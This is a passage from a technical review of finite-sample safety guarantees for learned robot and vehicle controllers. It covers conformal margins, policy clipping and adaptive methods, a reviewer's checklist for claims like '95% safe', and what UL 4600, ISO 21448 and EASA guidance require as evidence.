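
The paper's example shows how badly this can fail. A point's position x must stay at or above zero, and it starts between 0 and 1. The model has the wrong sign, so it predicts that a positive action raises x when such an action actually lowers x. The calibration controller always applies −0.3, which raises x, so every episode is safe. In 90% of two-second episodes, the model error never exceeds 1.34.

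A barrier controller with this margin calculates that it must push x up, but the action it initially applies, between 0.84 and 1.34, drives x down. Every episode leaves the safe region, and even one that starts at x = 1 does so within about 0.63 seconds. More episodes from the old controller would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the model error under that controller.

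With the enlarged margin, the next controller satisfies its safety or stability condition with probability at least 1 − α, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. Unlike the car's planner, this controller reacts to the measured state throughout the episode, and the first controller need not be safe. The theorem also requires that the system be deterministic, so that only the starting state is random, and that the controller always have an action that satisfies the condition with the enlarged margin. The sensitivity bound again grows exponentially with episode length. The closed-form update again requires κ < 1, and the convergence result again requires κ < 1/3.

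In the example with the wrong sign, the update correctly yields no valid margin, because no margin can compensate for a model that gets the direction of the action's effect wrong. Adding 1 to r raises the action by 1 and the largest model error by at least 2, so κ is at least 2.

### Keeping the new policy close to a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do not need a bound on how the world reacts. They start from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable and limit how far a new policy can depart from it. Both policies must choose their actions at random with known probabilities, π₀(a|x) for the safe policy and π(a|x) for the new one, where x is the situation and a the action. The deployed policy has probabilities proportional to

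min( π(a|x), c × π₀(a|x) )

This is called clipping. A small limit c recovers the safe policy, and a very large one recovers the new policy.

Suppose the robot with two routes has so far taken the passage in 10% of runs and the detour in the rest, and the optimised policy would take the passage in 90%. If the robot hits the wall in 15.9% of its runs through the passage and never on the detour, the risk is 1.6% under the old policy and 14.3% under the optimised one. With c = 0.42, the clipped values are 0.042 for the passage and 0.1 for the detour. After they are scaled to add up to 1, the robot takes the passage in 30% of runs, and the risk is 4.7%.

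The engineer can estimate this risk by reweighting the old runs. The deployed policy takes the passage about three times as often as the old one, so each old run through the passage gets a weight of about three, and each run on the detour gets a weight of 0.78. The unknown probability of a collision after a given action is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the weights, which depend only on the action probabilities. The method also adds one imaginary run with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. With 1,000 old runs whose frequencies match the probabilities exactly, this raises the estimate from 4.7% to 5.0%.

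The search for c starts at a very small value and stops before the first value at which this conservative estimate exceeds α. For a 5% limit, that gives about 0.42. The data determine c, so the search itself could favour an estimate that is too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues account for this with a stability term ε, the average relative change in c when the calculation leaves out one data point instead of another. If the loss is always between 0 and B, then

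expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

For collisions, B is 1. With α = 5% and ε = 2%, the limit is 6.9%. ε is an average over possible data sets, so a single calibration set does not determine it. The guarantee is also marginal. In the example, a robot that has entered the passage has a 15.9% risk.

The theorem requires exact weights, which involve a sum over every ordering of the data. Twenty data points already have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the earlier policies by a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, but the theorem does not cover these approximations.

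Their tests of policy control did not involve closed-loop control either. In one, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and the method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target on three data sets. One covered robot-arm movements, but the learner only selected rows from a table. In the other, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. A moderate limit on infeasible proposals also led to slightly better solutions, probably because the model wasted fewer proposals.

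The method also assumes that situations come from a fixed distribution, but in a control loop the robot's action changes the next situation. The engineer could treat a whole episode as one decision and multiply the ratios of all its steps, but a ratio of only 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of 117, and a few episodes would dominate the estimate. An ordinary model predictive controller also chooses only one action in each state, so the old policy usually gives the new action a probability of zero and the ratio is undefined. The engineer would have to add randomness to the safe controller before collecting the data.

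### Correcting the margin after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about why the errors change. It adjusts the risk level used for the margin at every step:

new level = old level + η × (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its region and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next margin larger, and each step without a miss lets the margin shrink a little. When the level is zero or below, the margin is infinite and a miss is impossible.

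The level can therefore never fall below −η(1 − α). Adding up all the updates, as for SAFE-BOCP, limits the number of misses in T steps to

αT + (initial level)/η + 1 − α

This limit holds for every sequence of errors, so it remains valid if the pedestrians react to the robot. With a target and initial level of 5% and η = 0.01, at most 55 of 1,000 steps (5.5%) can be misses. A common two-sided version of the bound uses one number for deviations above and below the target. Here that number is 9.6 percentage points, which greatly overstates how far the miss rate can exceed the target.

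The limit on misses over a long run does not protect any single episode. If the 1,000 steps form 20 episodes of 50 steps, 55 misses are enough for two in every episode. Misses can also cluster. If the robot crosses an empty square for 1,000 steps without a miss, the level rises from 5% to 55%, so the margin covers only 45% of recent errors. When a crowd arrives, the robot could then have a miss at all 50 steps of the next episode, and the average over the 1,050 steps would still be 4.8%.

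An infinite margin also rules out every route, so the robot needs a fallback for these steps. The formula gives no limit on collisions while the robot is using the fallback.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a robot whose own position is uncertain and which moves among up to hundreds of pedestrians. A safety shield blocks actions based on the prediction regions. The stated goal concerns a long-run average, the expected share of time steps at which the robot keeps a safe distance from pedestrians. The paper also states that each region contains the pedestrians with the target probability, but a long-run average does not imply this.

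In the worked example, the margin comes from the last 30 prediction errors and the step size is 0.0008. At a level of 5%, the largest of the 30 errors sets the margin. It would take 24 misses in a row to lower the level enough to change this, and the margin would then become infinite. Over a short run, the margin therefore adapts mainly because new errors replace old ones in the window, while the update that the guarantee depends on has almost no effect. A larger step size would make the margin respond sooner but also fluctuate more.

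Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same kind of update to decisions. After each step, it makes the planner more cautious if the observed loss was above the target and less cautious if it was below. The engineer can therefore control near misses or violations without constructing a prediction region. The average loss approaches the target or falls below it if a sufficiently cautious setting reliably lowers the loss.

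CAP's adaptive penalty weight follows an update of this form. Summing the updates shows that the average safety cost over T episodes exceeds the limit by at most the total rise in the weight divided by aT, where a is the step size. If the weight stays bounded, any average excess shrinks to zero as T grows. As with SAFE-BOCP, the bound allows violations in early episodes.

### Shifts from outside

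Pedestrians may also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as rain or the evening rush hour. This is easier to handle because a larger margin does not affect these causes. The engineer can measure the new conditions, compute a margin for them and keep it as long as they last.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Environments Shift* with an observable quantity that describes the conditions, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generative diffusion model to generate prediction errors typical of each value of this quantity. During operation, the robot measures the current value, generates artificial calibration errors for it and computes a conformal threshold from them. It then enlarges the threshold by a correction based on the distance between the generated and real error distributions.

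Each episode has one score, the largest scaled error over all times, prediction steps and pedestrians, so a valid threshold covers everyone at once.

The weak point is the distance between the two distributions. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from real data recorded under the present conditions or, if there are none, under the most similar conditions. In the second case, the guarantee depends on how well the similar conditions represent the present ones. The measured quantity must also capture whatever has changed. If people walk differently because the ground is icy and the robot measures only traffic density, the correction could be too small.

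The experiment tested the method on a simulated car that shared a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. Its ten versions differed in the obstacles' directions of travel. The measured quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period. The model trained on five versions, and four of the other five lay between them, so the test mostly required interpolation.

When the car followed its initial plan without replanning, margins from the original calibration data led to frequent violations. Using artificial data without the correction also failed in some cases. With the correction, the car was nearly always safe, and coverage met the 90% target in all ten versions. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, which is another reason to measure coverage and collisions separately.

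Generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors and solving the planning problem took less than 0.5 seconds per step on average. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated car chose a new action every 0.125 seconds, so this result does not show that the planner could keep up.

They leave shifts caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work. Their method could widen the margin for the rush hour in the square, but its guarantee would not cover people who step aside because the robot now passes closer to them.

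## What evidence a reviewer needs

A reviewer who decides whether a robot may operate, such as a regulator or a customer's safety engineer, usually receives a claim like "the controller is 95% safe" with a test report. Eight questions are enough to find out whether that claim is a finite-sample guarantee, and the reviewer can answer most of them from the test log and the code.

### Questions for a claimed guarantee

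| Question | Adequate answer | What defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is the event per step or per episode? | any violation in an episode of stated length | a per-step rate presented as the risk of an episode |
| What is random, and what are α, δ and n? | a list of everything that varies, where its values come from, and the three numbers | a percentage with no n, or no δ for a claim about one deployed controller |
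| What is the independent unit? | episodes with separately drawn starts and conditions | an n that counts time steps, or repeated runs from one start |
| Did the engineer freeze the controller before calibration and testing? | one software version in every log, older than the first run | any change after someone saw results, including a change to λ |
| Which constants does the proof assume? | a derivation for each, or an estimate with its own failure probability | a constant chosen because the controller worked with it |
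| Does the code use the quantity in the theorem? | the formula next to the line of code that computes it | a heuristic or an approximation that the proof does not cover |
| What happens when the planner finds no valid plan? | the fallback, how often it ran, and the violations while it ran | a report that leaves those episodes out |
| Do calibration conditions match deployment? | the same sites, people and speeds, or a bound on the effect of any difference | a new site or policy with the old data |

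The kite study is a good model for listing what is random. Karg and colleagues name everything that can differ between two flights: the starting state, the controller's first estimate of that state, and the full sequence of disturbances, including sensor noise. Anything missing from the list stays constant in the tests, so the bound does not cover changes in it. For example, tests in a simulator that gives the controller the robot's exact position cannot support a claim about a robot that must estimate its position.

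A percentage can also describe a component instead of the whole robot. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) uses statistical studies of a vehicle's components to argue for or against its safety, and explains why it matters whether a condition on a component is sufficient or necessary for the safety of the whole vehicle. Keeping pedestrians' movements inside their prediction regions is sufficient for safety only when the planner has a valid plan and the robot follows it. A reviewer who receives a figure of 95% coverage therefore still needs evidence that the planner produces valid plans and that the robot follows them.

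Counting time steps instead of episodes makes a test look larger than it is. Fifty clean episodes of 200 steps contain 10,000 clean steps, for which the zero-violation formula gives an upper limit of 0.03% per step at 95% confidence. If the steps are independent, this limit compounds over 200 steps to 5.8% per episode, the same limit the formula gives for 50 clean episodes. If the steps are not independent, the 0.03% limit is unjustified, but the 5.8% limit still holds as long as the episodes are independent.

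Freezing is harder for a planner with a conformal margin, because the margin is computed from the calibration data and then changes the controller. The engineer has to freeze everything else and then show either that the scores don't depend on the margin, as in the linear systems described earlier, or that a bound on the reaction covers the change.

Data can refute an assumed constant but can't confirm it, so a physical limit is better evidence for it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, for example, suggest making the first margin large enough for any policy the car may use. If the predictor expects a pedestrian to stand still, and nobody in the area can move faster than 3 m/s, a margin of 6 m covers any two-second episode. This margin may be too wide in practice, but a reviewer can check the reasoning.

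To check the code, the reviewer can ask for the value of β the program used and recompute it from the formula. Published papers do not always make this possible. For example, Fiedler and colleagues note that the original SafeOpt paper does not report its exact experimental settings. They also note that Bayesian optimisation programs often refit the kernel's settings during the search. The theorem assumes a fixed kernel, so a program that refits it can lose the guarantee even if it uses the correct formula for β.

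Excluding episodes can greatly change a result. Suppose the planner found no valid plan in 60 of 300 test episodes, and the report describes only the other 240, all without a violation. Those 240 episodes give an upper limit of 1.2% on the violation rate, but only for episodes in which planning succeeded. If the 60 excluded episodes count as violations, the limit is about 24%. The reviewer needs the logs of those 60 episodes to see what the robot did and judge which limit is closer to the truth.

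### Experiments that test a guarantee

A claim can still be false when a paper answers all eight questions adequately, because proofs can contain mistakes and programs can contain bugs. For methods that use calibration data, the most direct test is to redraw the calibration set many times in a simulator and measure the risk each time, as Lee and colleagues did for their cruise controller. If the claim has δ = 5% and the risk exceeds α for ten or more of 100 sets, that is good evidence against the claim, since the chance of this would be less than 3% if the claim were correct.

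Each risk estimate has to come from enough test episodes, because too few can make a valid method look invalid. A controller with a true risk of 4.5% appears to exceed a 5% limit in 29% of tests with 200 episodes, but in less than 1% of tests with 10,000.

Redrawing can also reveal subtle bugs. If the engineer uses artificial errors from a known distribution, they can calculate the true risk for each margin without running test episodes. In the earlier example with 100 calibration errors, a program that mistakenly picks the 95th smallest instead of the 96th has an average risk of 5.94% instead of 4.95%, and about 200 redraws make the difference obvious. A distribution-free method has to work for every distribution, so one artificial distribution with too little coverage shows that the proof or the program is wrong. Success with many distributions doesn't establish the general claim, which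 requires a mathematical proof.

A real robot rarely provides enough data for several independent datasets, so engineers often split one pool of recorded episodes at random repeatedly. This can reveal an unstable margin, but the splits share episodes, so an unrepresentative pool biases the results from all of them in the same direction.

The choice of confidence interval for violation counts can decide whether a safety claim passes. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier mileage estimates for self-driving cars, including RAND's 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For zero to ten fatal crashes, it instead uses the "mid-P exact" method and requires the upper limit on the ratio of the automated to the conventional crash rate to be below one. This is better than the Gaussian approximation,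 but despite its name, the method counts only half the probability of the observed result, so the chance of a false claim can exceed δ. After 50 episodes without a violation, the upper limit is 4.5% with mid-P and 5.8% with Clopper–Pearson, so a claim that the violation rate is below 5% passes only with mid-P.

Results by subgroup can show problems that are not visible in the overall rate. If 299 clean episodes include 15 with snow, the overall limit is 1%, but the limit for snow is 18%. The engineer should name the subgroups before the test and divide δ among them. Someone who looks through dozens of subgroups afterwards will probably find one that looks bad by chance, and can also leave out one that really is bad.

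In a deliberate shift test, the engineer changes the conditions in steps, such as by making the floor more slippery, and records the violation rate at each step. If the claim covers up to a 10% loss of grip, a violation rate clearly above α at an 8% loss refutes it. A failure at a 30% loss is outside the claim, but the operator can use it to decide when to keep the robot indoors. If the method accounts for how people react to the robot, the engineer should also vary the robot's speed or margin, because changing the weather doesn't test that part of the proof.

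A comparison between a conformal planner and a penalty planner is fair only if both do the task equally well. In the two-route example, the conformal planner takes the detour, needs 14 seconds and doesn't hit the wall. A penalty planner with λ = 10 takes the passage and hits the wall in 15.9% of runs if the true spread is 0.6 m. This comparison overstates the conformal planner's advantage, because a penalty planner with any λ above 16 takes the same detour in the same 14 seconds. A better procedure is to tune λ on separate episodes until both planners have the same average time and completion rate, and then to count violations in fresh episodes with the same starts and disturbances. A test that detects the difference between a 2% and a 4% risk 80% of the time needs about 1,100 independent episodes for each planner. Even if the two planners are equally safe, the conformal method may be worth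 using because it sets the margin from recorded errors and the engineer doesn't have to search for λ.

### A submission with 50 clean runs

Here is an invented submission:

1. "The planner subtracts 20 times the ensemble's disagreement from the score of each plan."
2. "Disagreement is high in dangerous places, so the robot avoids danger."
3. "In 50 runs in our test hall, the robot never touched a wall."
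4. "The system is therefore 95% safe."

Line 1 describes the planner and contains no claim about risk. The reviewer should ask when the engineer chose the 20, because the answer determines how much weight line 3 deserves.

Line 2 is a claim about the world, so it needs its own data. It was false in Wang's arena, for example. The engineer can delete the line, because the count in line 3 doesn't depend on it.

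Line 3 contains all the statistical evidence. The event is clearly defined as any contact with a wall during a run, but this excludes contact with people and furniture. The reviewer should check that the 50 starting positions and floor conditions were drawn independently, that nobody stopped a run early to prevent a contact, and that all 50 runs used the same software. If the engineer drove ten times from each of five starts, and runs from the same start always end the same way, the effective sample size is five, and five runs without contact only give an upper bound on the risk of 45% at 95% confidence.

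The 95% in line 4 could be the share of safe runs or the confidence in the result, and the claim needs a number for each. If the engineer means a risk of at most 5% with 95% confidence, 50 clean runs narrowly fail to establish the claim, because they allow a risk of up to 5.8%. A controller with a true risk of exactly 5% has a 7.7% chance of completing 50 runs without contact, which is more than the 5% that δ permits. No result from 50 runs could have established the claim. Six or more contacts would have refuted it, and fewer would have left it open.

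If the engineer raised λ from 5 to 10 and then to 20 until the robot completed these 50 runs without contact, even the 5.8% bound no longer holds, because the runs helped choose the controller. A weaker bound holds if the engineer fixed a list of, say, ten weights in advance and ran each one in the same 50 episodes. Dividing δ by ten, as in Karg and colleagues' theorem, gives a bound of 10.1%.

The smallest correction depends on when the engineer chose λ. If λ was final before the first run, rewriting line 4 is enough: "With 95% confidence, this version of the controller touches a wall in at most 5.8% of runs under the conditions of our test hall." To keep the 5% limit, the engineer needs nine more clean runs, for a total of 59. Adding them after seeing the first 50 is legitimate only if a single contact would end the claim, not if the engineer would have responded to it by continuing to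 93 runs, the number that allows one contact.

If the engineer tuned λ on the 50 runs, the 5.8% figure is not valid, however the claim is worded. The engineer would need to fix λ at 20 and complete 59 new runs without contact. The planner doesn't need to change in either case. A claim about the customer's building needs runs in that building or evidence that the hall represents it.

### What standards and guidance ask for

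Standards for autonomous vehicles leave most of these numbers to the manufacturer. UL 4600 is a US standard for products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case, which UL, its publisher, defines as a structured set of claims, argument and evidence that the product is acceptably safe for deployment. UL says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and does not cover road testing or acceptable risk levels. The scope of the March 2023 edition, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". The repaired line 4 could support one claim in a safety case, but the manufacturer would still have to argue that touching a wall in 5% of runs is acceptable.

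UL 4600 requires manufacturers to collect statistics after deployment. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that they must define safety performance indicators, which are fleet measurements that can contradict the safety case, and must act when an indicator crosses its limit. This monitoring is useful because a change in conditions can invalidate a certificate without any visible sign, but it can be slow to detect the problem. Suppose the safety case claims a 1% risk per episode and the manufacturer investigates after four or more violations in 100 episodes. If the claim is true, the chance of an investigation is 1.8% per 100 episodes. If the risk has risen to 3%, the chance is still only 35%.

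In the United States, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require safety cases for autonomous trucks that cross state lines. According to ULSE, UL's standards organisation, the evidence would have to show that such a truck is at least as safe as one without automated driving. This comparison requires a bound on the difference between two rates, which takes even more data than checking one rate against a fixed limit.

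ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers hazards caused by an inadequate design or specification rather than a failed part, such as a planner with too small a margin. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) explains two quantities that engineers use when applying the standard. They use the acceptance criterion to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The validation target is the amount of testing, in hours or representative miles, needed to show that the vehicle meets that criterion. In the terms used here, the criterion corresponds to α, and the target corresponds to the n that follows from α and δ.

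There is less agreement on how to calculate the target. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, studied how ISO 21448 requires or suggests quantitative validation, and proposed changes to its risk terminology and guidance. Targets can also be too large to meet by driving alone. *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* reports criteria as low as 10⁻¹² incidents per hour or mile and targets as high as 10¹³ miles. Even at 95% confidence, the zero-violation formula requires 3 trillion miles without a violation for a criterion of 10⁻¹² per mile. The fleet of 100 cars in RAND's example would need more than 130,000 years to drive that far, so a manufacturer with such a criterion also has to rely on arguments about components and scenarios.

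Aviation guidance comes closer to a finite-sample guarantee. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks applicants in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" and to verify them on test data. It writes such a bound as

P( G < ε ) > 1 − δ

where G is the gap between a model's error in development and its expected error in operation, and the probability covers the draw of the training data. One formula it offers, with d for the complexity of the model family (its VC dimension) and n for the number of training examples, is

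G < √( ( d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / n )

With d = 1 million, n = 10 million and δ = 5%, the right side is 0.55, which is almost uninformative for an error rate between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks. In the meantime, it accepts bounds from a large separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity.

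EASA also addresses some of the errors in the invented submission. For safety-related applications, the test data must share no data point with the training and validation data, and EASA warns that changing the model after a poor test may require a new independent test set. Sharing no data point is a weaker condition than statistical independence, because two camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but provide almost the same evidence. EASA also asks for tests with inputs from outside the intended conditions and with inputs designed to cause errors. It doesn't accept systems that continue to learn in operation, which would probably exclude a margin that adapts after every miss.

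EASA's objective requires a bound on a model's error on data like its training data, but a controller can change which inputs the model receives, so an applicant could meet the objective and still have no limit on violations per flight. Issue 02 also covers only systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA (2026) has since proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and operations without a human present, and took comments on it until 12 August 2026. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

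For now, applicants largely choose the method themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods meet EASA's objectives. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) suggests questions for other countries' aviation authorities, such as whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and how it connects to the safety assessment. EASA doesn't suggest asking for a confidence level or a number of independent trials. An authority that used only these questions could accept the 50 clean runs without noticing that they don't support the claim.

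### Hazards that the number leaves out

A safety engineer may object that this attention to α and δ is misplaced, because serious accidents often come from hazards that nobody included in the tests. Suppose a robot has a certified risk of at most 1%, but the test hall had no glass doors, and in the customer's building the robot drives into one in 3% of episodes. The total risk can then be 4%. Ten times as many runs in the hall could lower the certified part to 0.1%, but the total only to 3.1%. An hour's walk through the building would have revealed the doors. A precise number can also lead people to end the discussion too early, because they may take "at most 1%, with 95% confidence" to cover everything that can go wrong.

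The objection is strong against certificates from a simulator, which contains only the hazards its programmers thought of. It is weaker against tests in the real building, because counting violations doesn't require a list of hazards. If the doors cause a crash in 3% of episodes, the chance of seeing no crash in 299 real episodes is about 0.01%. The engineer's confidence in the hazard analysis would also remain untested without a stated limit and a test that can fail.

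Counting does not help find rare hazards. A hazard that appears once in 10,000 episodes is absent from 97% of tests with 299 episodes, yet it may be fatal. Finding it takes people who know the site and ask what could go wrong there, and UL 4600 requires manufacturers to keep a hazard log for this purpose. The reviewer can ask for the test results and the log together, with each hazard marked as present in or absent from the test episodes. For each absent hazard, the engineer then has to provide a separate argument or a physical safeguard, such as a bumper that stops the motors on contact with glass.
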